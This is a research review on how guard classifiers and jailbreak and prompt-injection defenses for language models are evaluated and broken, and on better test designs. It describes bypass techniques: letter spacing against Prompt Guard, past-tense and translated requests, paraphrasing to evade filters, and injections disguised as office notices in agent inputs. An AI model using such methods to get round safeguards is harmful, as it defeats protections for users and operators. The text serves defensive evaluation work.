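A guard reads a text x and returns a score p(x) between 0 and 1. Its developers collect texts labeled as attacks or as harmless, then adjust the guard to minimize the average of

−log p(x) over the attacks and −log(1 − p(x)) over the harmless texts.

The guard blocks any text that scores above a set threshold. Unlike a perplexity filter, which needs no examples of attacks, a guard depends heavily on the examples its developers chose.

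The label "attack" can mean either harmful content or manipulation. Moderation models such as Llama Guard flag harmful content, such as a request for help with a crime. Detectors such as Prompt Guard flag manipulation, such as a role-play jailbreak or a hidden instruction, regardless of the attacker's goal.

Either type can learn to recognize where a text came from instead of what it asks for. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. After he merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A classifier trained on such data can lower its loss by learning that business emails are harmless and that anything in the style of a certain jailbreak collection is an attack. A simple classifier given only a language model's internal activations identified which dataset a prompt came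 from 96.6% of the time.

Guards that check answers can learn a different shortcut, treating refusal wording as a sign of a safe answer, because developers often build their training data with models that refuse harmful requests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guards from six families for this shortcut and found that it grew stronger the more completely the wording expressed a refusal. Two guards trained on a differently built dataset, or on data derived from it, were much less affected. The paper also traced the shortcut to a small set of components inside the guards, which allowed a repair without full retraining.

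### Spaced letters and missing keywords

In July 2024, Meta released Prompt Guard, a classifier trained on a large corpus of attacks to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks (*Prompt-Guard-86M*, 2024). Within days, researchers at Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, found that they could defeat it by putting spaces between the letters of a prompt and removing the punctuation. Language models could still read the spaced text, but Prompt Guard's detection rate on 450 harmful prompts fell from 100% to 0.2%, according to Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*.

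The attack is naive to use, but the researchers found it by comparing Prompt Guard with the general language model Meta built it from. Training had hardly changed the numbers that represent single letters, so they guessed that the guard had learned little about text broken into letters. Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it.

The starting figure of 100% is harder to explain. The report gives no result for harmless prompts, so the guard could have scored 100% by flagging almost everything. In 2025, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* reported average scores of only 0.29 to 0.41 for three versions of Prompt Guard on plain harmful requests, and 0.95 to 0.98 when a known jailbreak template was added around them. The studies may have used different versions of the guard or counted its labels differently.

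A keyword filter is the simplest example of the same weakness. OWASP, a software security organization, maintains a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simple defenses against five of them, mostly on small mock servers. One defense refused any prompt that matched one of eight patterns, such as the name of a famous jailbreak. Maiorano then had a language model paraphrase each of 60 attacks five times, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words.

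The filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of 100 paraphrases (5%). It also blocked 2 of 8 original attempts to extract the application's hidden instructions and none of the 40 paraphrases. These samples are small, and it is unsurprising that a filter that looks for certain words missed prompts written to avoid them. It had also missed most of the originals. Paraphrasing didn't affect limits on how many requests a user could send, because those limits didn't depend on wording.

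A trained guard could in principle do better, because it can learn that two wordings mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) proposes testing this directly by checking whether a guard gives an answer and all its paraphrases the same label. The test measures only consistency, so a guard that labeled everything safe would pass.

### Withholding a whole dataset

Developers usually test a guard by cross-validation. They shuffle all their prompts together, train on four-fifths, test on the rest, and repeat until every prompt has been tested once. Each round's test prompts are left out of training, but other prompts from the same datasets are not, so the guard can still score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

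Fomin compared cross-validation with a stricter method. He trained a classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one he had left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The classifier was simple and used the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as input. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when he withheld whole datasets.

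The gap of 8.4 points sounds modest, but it means that the classifier ranked a pair in the wrong order 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. It also hides much larger differences between datasets. Six of them came with official test sets, which allowed a comparison of accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | Contents | Others from the dataset in training | Whole dataset withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
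| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| enron | ordinary business emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| deepset | overridden instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |

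The overall gap is smaller than most of these because the benchmark also contains about 20,000 ordinary instructions, which the classifier almost always labels correctly under either method. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, the average gap was 12.5 points.

The emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. Withholding them from the training data raised the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company whose customers write in a style missing from the training data could see a similar increase.

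The gap appeared with all four language models Fomin tested fully and ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Which attacks the classifier missed depended on the model. It caught 98.9% of the instructions hidden in the output of software tools with Llama 3.1 8B, but none of them with the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin split the activations into separate features and checked how much each feature's weight in the classifier depended on any one dataset. If w is a feature's weight with all the data and w₋ᵢ its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

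r = min over i of w₋ᵢ / w.

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less. But switching off those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

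Testing a classifier on a withheld dataset can still be too easy if a similar dataset remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. The classifier caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin withheld one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he withheld both.

### Young's new prompts

Most developers don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to withhold part of it, but outsiders can write new prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts gave a professional reason for the request, such as academic research or a company's security check. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

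These accuracies combine two abilities, blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversations, but only 10 of the new prompts are harmless. A guard that never blocked anything would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points, even though it had learned no shortcut.

The table gives detection rates for the attacks alone, as percentages calculated from Young's totals. It includes ranges because Young doesn't report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

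| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 83–84 | 37–45 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so its apparent drop of 26 points is not real. The three guards with the best public scores did have large drops. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young singled out for generalizing best, caught about half of the attacks in each set but also blocked 34% of harmless prompts.

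Some of the labels are doubtful, though. The new "attacks" include a customer asking for a late refund after a grandmother's death and, apparently, a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. A shop may not want its chatbot to grant the refund, but a guard trained to find harmful content has no reason to block the request. Young reports that the people who labeled the prompts agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same standard, which the guards' developers may not have meant to enforce. Part of Qwen3Guard's drop may therefore come from correctly allowing harmless prompts.

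Young also varied the instructions given to five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within one point across seven versions, which Young took as a sign that it understood harm in general. But Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts, so stable accuracy across instructions is weak evidence that a guard will handle new attacks.

Two of the guards sometimes failed by answering a prompt instead of labeling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this 13.6% of the time, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B 11.1%. In one case, the guard wrote the fake news article that the prompt asked for.

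### A detector that scored zero

The most dramatic fall comes from Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, most of whom work for the company that developed the guard of that name. They compared it with other detectors using F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A detector from the security company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study. On 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, its F1 was 0.000. It caught none of the harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Neves and colleagues took this as evidence that the detector had memorized known attacks and couldn't generalize.

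The 50 prompts, however, included injections and jailbreaks, while the JailbreakBench prompts are direct requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a president. ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections, and a direct request contains none. The detector's score of zero on JailbreakBench therefore doesn't show memorization.

The F1 score also depends on the threshold. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged all 200 would have an F1 of 0.667. GuardNet scored only a little higher, at 0.714, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

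Fomin tested the same ProtectAI detector on each type of attack separately. It again caught 0% of plain harmful requests, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. It caught only 8.0% of injections hidden in emails, documents or tool output. The 8.0% is much more damaging than the 0%, because the detector is meant to find injections. Fomin had to convert conversations into plain text for the detector, which may have lowered the figure.

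An earlier comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), found the same weakness on plain harmful requests, which it sorted into 11 categories. Prompt Guard caught 0% to 20% of the requests, depending on the category, and ProtectAI's LLM Guard caught at most 3.3%, though both recognized some known jailbreak patterns. GPT-4, simply asked whether a request was harmful, caught at least 70% in every category except expert advice, where it caught 30%.

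The model behind the guard will usually refuse a plain harmful request, so a guard that ignores such requests may do no harm. The more dangerous prompts are those that get past both the guard and the model. For example, putting a request in the past tense has made models less likely to refuse it, without adding anything that looks like a jailbreak template. None of these studies tested such prompts against a guard and a model together.

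Adding a moderation guard only partly solves the problem. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% of the plain requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks. Even if the two never caught the same jailbreak, together they would have caught only 77% of them.

### Overfitting, contamination and the wrong test

A low score on unfamiliar prompts can have several causes, and they call for different repairs:

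| Cause | What happened | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | The guard learned features of familiar datasets or templates | Withhold whole datasets from training |
| Contamination | The training data contained the test prompts or near copies of them | Search the training data, or test with prompts written after training ended |
| Use outside its purpose | The test contains something the guard wasn't trained to find | Score each type of attack separately, including the type it was built for |

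Fomin's study gives the clearest evidence of overfitting, because he trained the classifiers himself and knew what data they were trained on. The exact duplicates he found across datasets were all harmless prompts. GuardNet's comparison mostly shows how a detector performs on a task it wasn't designed for.

Young's results are harder to classify. He suggested that contamination might have inflated the public scores, but acknowledged that he couldn't prove it. Many of the public jailbreaks had circulated since 2022 or 2023, and a developer would sensibly train a guard on them. A guard trained this way does protect against those jailbreaks, and the mistake is treating its score as a forecast for new ones. Testing the guards on lightly reworded public prompts would have helped separate the causes, because a guard's score should drop if it had memorized the prompts but stay about the same if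 it had learned their general style.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) points out that general benchmarks such as JailbreakBench and HarmBench are designed to test language models, and that testers often use them with attacks optimized against one particular model. A guard's score on those prompts therefore partly reflects the model the attacks targeted.

### The cost of false alarms

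The main argument for a narrow detector is that catching plain harmful requests means flagging innocent ones too. A toxicology student and a poisoner may ask about the same symptoms. Lowering a single guard's threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. In an extreme case from Fomin's tests, a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of plain harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

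Even a much lower rate can be a problem, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If a share π of prompts are attacks and a guard catches a share d of them while flagging a share f of harmless prompts, the number of false alarms for each attack caught is

f(1 − π) / (dπ).

Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge with four sets of instructions and measured how many hidden injections it caught with each. The last column applies the formula to a hypothetical service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

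| Judge's instructions | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms per attack caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% | 127 |
| Hidden injections named | 23.5% | 0.5% | 21 |
| Three examples given | 46.0% | 3.5% | 76 |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 203 |

The security analyst has the best score in the first column of figures, but it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, too many for an email assistant to use it. For a single guard with an adjustable threshold, catching more attacks means raising more false alarms, but a better guard can catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. The second set of instructions, for example, beat the first on both measures. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and flagged only 3.0% of harmless prompts, although the harmful requests came from well-known public datasets.

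Ignoring the trade-off can also make a weak guard look good. Young found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version, and suggested that smaller guards may generalize better. The smaller model caught 57.6% of attacks, compared with 21.8% for the larger one, but it also flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3%. It may have caught more attacks simply because it flags more prompts of any kind.

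Relying on familiar words also causes false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) measured them in StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses trained into software agents. StruQ wrongly flagged 70% to 71% of harmless cases containing trigger words, whatever the context. SecAlign wrongly flagged 3.3% to 6.7% when the words were general, but 45% to 65% when they came from a security context.

Moderation guards seem to have improved. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 caught between 43% and 87% of plain harmful requests, depending on the category. When Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems in 2026, the best specialized guards caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general models, with similarly few false alarms. The specialized guards were typically about five times as fast. General models had a higher median detection rate for jailbreaks on three of four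 datasets and flagged fewer harmless prompts, but the leading commercial ones cost 10 to 100 times as much to run.

Waibl and colleagues also reworded the machine-written texts in their moderation tests to keep guards from recognizing the style of the model that wrote them. But they included only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. That would have excluded questions like the toxicology student's, which are the ones most likely to cause a false alarm.

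## How defenses are now tested and how they could be, 2025 and 2026

Guard classifiers often do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed the same of many other defenses for language models. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses, adapting the attack to each one. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

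### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special symbols to separate the user's task from outside text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the task after the outside text, and RPO adds a safety instruction optimized by an algorithm. Three others train the model on attacks: circuit breakers, StruQ, and MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that resists prompt injection. Four are guard classifiers: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor.

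The other two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's task with a request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions probably came from the text it was reading.

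All four kinds of attacker propose texts, test them, and revise the best ones. The gradient attacker was GCG, which the team used only against RPO. The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model without safety training, whose weights the team kept adjusting to favor attacks that worked. The search attacker kept a pool of attacks, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the promising ones, and stopped after 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

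The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and in every case against circuit breakers and StruQ. With Data Sentinel in place, it made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The attacker also found ways to score well without succeeding, such as repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, so the team manually checked the attacks scored as successful.

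The search attacker worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while the attacker hides instructions in the text the agent reads. The table compares the search with the benchmark's own fixed attack. All figures are percentages except the median number of queries, which covers only successful searches.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini: search | Gemini: median queries | Gemini: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
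| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 | 0 | 69 |
| ProtectAI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A designer who tested only that attack on that model would have recorded a perfect score for any defense, including one that did nothing.

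The search found mostly ordinary prose. Many of the texts looked like office notices telling the agent to complete some administrative step before the user's task. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Although the search was sophisticated, a person with no technical skill could have written many of the attacks. On Gemini, the search typically needed only a few dozen queries.

Some defenses may still have helped. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though the team ran the search only once per scenario and results varied a lot between runs. The team also left out defenses in which the agent plans its actions before reading any outside text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Those defenses suit only some tasks, but without them, the study doesn't show that every kind of defense fails.

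### People compared with the search

The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The 100% figure therefore depends heavily on the number of people. If each of 100 people independently had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would do so 99.4% of the time. The search had only one run per scenario, and more runs would probably have raised its score. The comparison shows that the search missed attacks that people could find, but not that a typical person is better than the search.

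The success rate per submission was far lower, but it is a poor measure of how well the defenses work. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it, even though a detector that can only block or remove text shouldn't make attacks easier. The organizers rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. Different people may also have attempted each challenge.

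### Whether detectors stop unsophisticated attackers

Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are still useful because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but their results give this limited support. AgentDojo's fixed attack is about as unsophisticated as an injection can be, and it succeeded 30% of the time on undefended Gemini. Prompt Guard cut that to 26%, Model Armor to 28% and ProtectAI to 15%. On Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded 35% of the time without a defense, and none of the three detectors cut that by more than four points.

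PIGuard stopped the fixed attack on both models, except in 1% of cases on Llama. But Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

Other evidence suggests that detectors mainly stop copied jailbreaks. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's detector caught most jailbreaks but few hidden injections. A detector trained on jailbreak templates would also find little to recognize in the false claims of ownership in Talos's logs. A company can reasonably use a detector against old prompts from the internet, as long as the detector doesn't block too much ordinary work, but it may not stop every attacker who lacks technical skill.

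### Fixed attacks in two defense papers from 2026

Defense papers published since then still use fixed attacks. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška et al., September 2026) introduced a defense that inserts punctuation marks into a prompt at positions chosen by an evolutionary search. The tests covered 33 open models and used 22 kinds of jailbreak as well as plain requests. A language model graded each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The defense cut the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 from 49.8% to 26.9%, with little effect on answers to harmless questions.

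The test includes some naive attacks, such as asking plainly or in a low-resource language. But the evolutionary search had trained on all 22 kinds of jailbreak, so only the underlying requests were new in the test. The same language model graded the answers in both training and testing. The average score also doesn't show how well an attacker's best option works. Under a random-search attack, the median answer still scored 8. Reš and colleagues say that they tested only attackers who don't know about the defense, and that this limitation is common in research on similar defenses.

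*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defense that works inside the model. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while writing an answer. If attention becomes more diffuse than it was for the prompt, the defense weakens or reverses part of the model's internal processing. Averaged across seven kinds of attack, it blocked 97.0% of attempts on Llama 3.1, 98.4% on Qwen2.5 and 89.3% on Gemma 2.

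AIM, the copied role-play prompt, was the most successful of the seven attacks on Llama and Gemma. It succeeded 11% of the time on Llama, where the average was 3%, and 17% of the time on Gemma, where the average was 11%. GCG never succeeded on Llama and succeeded 8% of the time on Gemma.

Dang and colleagues used the same attack prompts for every defense so that any difference in results would come from the defense. This is a sound way to compare defenses, but it means no attack was adjusted to beat TERM. They left adaptive attacks and longer conversations to future research.

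### The limits of adaptive attackers

Requiring an adaptive attacker with a large budget would fix the most obvious fault in both papers. Knowing the defense can help the attacker a lot. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

However, an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill and effort, as the broken image defenses showed. It also costs more, and if nearly all defenses fail, it may not help a buyer choose between them. Publishing the number of queries an attack needed would help. Against Gemini, the median rose only from 13 queries with no defense to 46 with PIGuard, the most resistant defense in the table.

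Nasr and colleagues warn designers against building defenses just to withstand their automated attacks. A defense that survives them may have resisted only those methods, and human attackers had already succeeded in cases where the automated search failed.

### A ladder of naive attacks

A test could start with a fixed sequence of naive attacks. The tester first sends each harmful request unchanged, then rewords it, translates it, and finally sends it many times. After each step, the tester reports the share of requests that have gotten past the defense at least once so far. The final share shows how well an attacker can do without optimization.

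The tester should run the same steps without the defense, because a low attack success rate may come from the model itself. The tester should also apply the same rewordings and translations to harmless requests. Otherwise, a filter that rejects everything in Zulu would appear to solve the problem of translated attacks.

The two 2026 papers already include parts of this ladder. Both test role-play prompts and requests in other languages, and *AlcaTRAz* also tests plain requests. But both emphasize averages across attacks, and *AlcaTRAz* sends each prompt to each model only about once. Combining the results for each request would take almost no extra work, since the data already exist.

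The ladder's main weakness is that designers can train on it. Such training may make a model refuse more harmless questions, as with the past tense, but those refusals would show up in the harmless half of the test. Testers can also use a different model to write new rewordings for each test, and keep some kinds of rewording secret. A defense that passes may still fail against a tailored attack or a patient person.

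### Withholding an attack family

Another option is to keep one attack family out of training and use it only for testing. This is stricter than withholding individual prompts, and it extends the withheld-dataset test for guard classifiers. It works only if the withheld family differs from the others in a way that affects the defense's performance.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) shows how hard that can be to judge. It presents AdvGuard, which looks for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. When the researchers withheld each of four attack families in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the withheld families, with no false alarms.

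AdvGuard links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided the similarity is high enough. It then gives each group of linked queries the score

s = Σ w_ij,

where w_ij is the similarity between linked queries i and j. Groups with unusually high scores go to a classifier, which looks at how the queries connect and how similar they are but not at what they ask.

The four attack families generate their queries differently, but they all seem to send many similar ones, and AdvGuard measures this similarity. In tests on conversations, flagging unusually high scores alone caught more than 99% of attack queries before the classifier ran. A family that is new to the classifier can therefore still be easy to detect because its queries resemble each other.

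AdvGuard seemed to do better on the withheld attacks than on familiar ones, which also suggests that the withheld test was easy. When Nayan and colleagues mixed familiar attacks with harmless queries, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the combination. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the withheld test used whole groups of queries instead of individual ones.

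A harder test would withhold attacks that don't send many similar queries. An attacker could reword each query thoroughly or split the queries among several accounts. Nayan and colleagues plausibly argue that these methods would make the attack less efficient, but they tested neither, and their threat model excludes cooperation between accounts.

A designer should identify the feature that the defense relies on and check whether the attack family withheld from training has it too. If it does, the test shows only that the withheld and training families share that feature. AdvGuard relies on similarity to earlier queries. A perplexity filter relies on improbable text, so withholding one gibberish attack while training on another would prove very little.

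### Paying people to break a defense

People can try attacks that nobody thought to put on a list. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of a defense, and that academics who design defenses spend time attacking their own and make it easy for others to try. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition beat every challenge, even though they didn't know whether a challenge had a defense.

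The competition had 40 challenges, and prize money averaged about $500 per challenge. It paid $8,000 to the top scorer and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Paying for short attacks encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it worked, which produced a large and varied collection of attacks. It also distorted the success rates, since those attempts are not a fair sample of what attackers would do.

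A bug bounty can find failures but is poor at measuring how often they occur. If nobody claims the reward, the defense may be strong, the reward may be too small, or few skilled people may have tried. Organizers can narrow this down by recording how many people took part, how long they spent and how many attempts they made. A fixed time limit, such as the half hour per request in Scale AI's study of circuit breakers, makes results easier to compare.

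### Simpler goals

Testing a chatbot's defenses is hard partly because testers must decide which answers are harmful. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removes this difficulty by defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple". Testers then don't need a judge to classify answers, and a defense's failure can't be attributed to a poor definition.

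Researchers trained three small language models not to say a particular word, using questions that would normally lead to it. The models then avoided the word on all 285 new questions. When the questions ended with suffixes found by GCG, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Retraining the models on ten of these suffixes protected them almost completely against ten new suffixes made in the same way. But when GCG searched again using the retrained models, they avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time.

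The retraining made the search harder. On one model, GCG needed a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps, up from 100 tokens and 500 steps. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt also seemed to work almost perfectly until the attacker accounted for the paraphrasing. Checking the answer for the word solved the problem completely.

Real harm can't be detected by looking for a single word like "purple", so a filter on answers has to rely on an imperfect classifier. A defense that can't stop a model from saying "purple" is unlikely to enforce a more complicated rule, but passing the test doesn't show whether the rule is right. Testers could also try the ladder on this test, for example by asking for the color in another tense or many times. Success is easy to score by checking for the word, so even thousands of tries would need no human checking.

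Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue more broadly for this approach. They recommend narrow test sets, such as explicit instructions to use slurs, along with open models and public leaderboards. They also suggest training a model to reveal a key only in response to a particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, so an attack method that doesn't find it is too weak.

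That would replace the check at very large ε from the 2019 checklist for image defenses. The check doesn't work for chatbots, because automated attacks with no limit on the text often fail where people succeed.

Schwinn and colleagues also give a strong argument against their own position. People, not automated attacks, discovered that requests phrased politely or in the past tense could get past safety training. Image defenses that did well against bounded noise later failed against simple color changes, which even a reliable test such as AutoAttack doesn't cover.

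They also predicted in February 2025 that few outsiders would retest language model defenses, because of the cost. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues had broken twelve of them. But several leading AI companies backed that team, so the prediction may still hold for ordinary university groups.

### Tests that would have caught earlier failures

For many of the failures since 2017, a fairly simple test would have been enough:

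| Defense | Test it passed | What later worked | Test that would have shown the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training for images | Optimized noise within ε | Rotations and shifts | A grid of ordinary image edits |
| Image classifier with random internal values | Standard gradient attacks | The same unmodified picture again | Submitting each picture many times |
| Retraining the last layer to remove a backdoor | Poison in 10% of the data | Poison in 1% of the data | Several amounts of poison |
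| Glaze | The designers' imitation script | Another common script, or upscaling with added noise | Popular tools chosen by outsiders |
| Perplexity filter | Gibberish suffixes | Readable attacks | Prompts written by people |
| GPT-4's refusal training | Requests in English | Translation into Zulu | Translation |
| GPT-4o's refusal training | Old suffixes | The past tense | Rewording, with repeated tries |
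| Prompt Guard | Harmful prompts with normal spacing | Spaces between letters | Simple changes of format |
| Circuit breakers | Automated attacks in one message | Conversations with people | Half an hour with skilled testers |
| TAR | One order of the attacker's training data | Other random seeds | Several seeds, keeping the worst result |

This table was compiled with hindsight. In 2023, a tester who planned to reword requests could easily have overlooked the past tense. Using broad categories of change and independent testers is therefore safer than relying on a list of past attacks. The table also leaves out defenses, such as k-Winners-Take-All, that fell only to an optimized attack tailored to them. Naive attacks alone might not have exposed their weaknesses.

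### How many trials a zero requires

A success rate of zero means little without the number of trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, after zero successes in 300 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

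The attacker may have more than one try. For an attacker with k independent tries, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(k/n):

| Trials without a success | Upper bound for one try | Upper bound for 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

TERM blocked every GCG attack on Llama 3.1. All the published GCG figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used 50 prompts. If so, the attack's true success rate could still be almost 6%.

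Trials also have to be independent. Sending 100 requests 30 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 100 requests. If 2% of all possible requests always succeed, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, however often the tester repeats each request. Testers should report the number of requests and the number of tries separately.

The same problem applies to attack families. AdvGuard caught nearly everything from four withheld families, but even if those four were a random sample, a perfect result would allow up to 53% of other families to defeat it. (At n = 4 the 3/n approximation is poor, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

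The judge can also miss successful attacks. If it detects a share t of them, the bound rises to about 3/(tn). For example, if the judge detects 80% of successful attacks, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

The bound on the failure rate covers only prompts like those in the test. Kim and colleagues found no failures in 285 ordinary questions, which gives an upper bound of about 1%. Adding an optimized suffix made the same models fail more than 96% of the time. Testing more ordinary questions would have tightened the bound but would not have revealed the failures caused by the suffix.

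### A reporting standard and its cost

A workable standard for chatbot defenses could combine the ladder with a smaller amount of human and automated testing. The tester writes each request in seven forms: plain, in the past tense, as a poem, with a false claim of permission, inside a copied role-play prompt, and in two other languages, one common and one rare. The costs below assume two cents to generate and grade each answer and $50 an hour for people's time, and they exclude the small cost of writing the different forms.

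| Part of the test | Amount | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 300 requests in seven forms, with and without the defense | $84 |
| Harmless requests | 300 requests in the same forms, with and without the defense | $84 |
| Repeated tries | 100 harmful requests, 100 tries each, with and without the defense | $400 |
| Checking the judge | 600 answers at two minutes each | $1,000 |
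| Human attackers | 40 requests, three people for half an hour each | $3,000 |
| Adaptive search | 50 requests, up to 800 queries each, with and without the defense | $3,200 |

The total is about $7,800. The search estimate includes an equal amount for the model that writes the attacks, and assumes that every search uses all its queries. Testing agents that take many steps to complete a task could cost ten times as much. A defense trained on attacks also needs at least one more training run, which withholds a family of attacks that differs in the feature the defense relies on.

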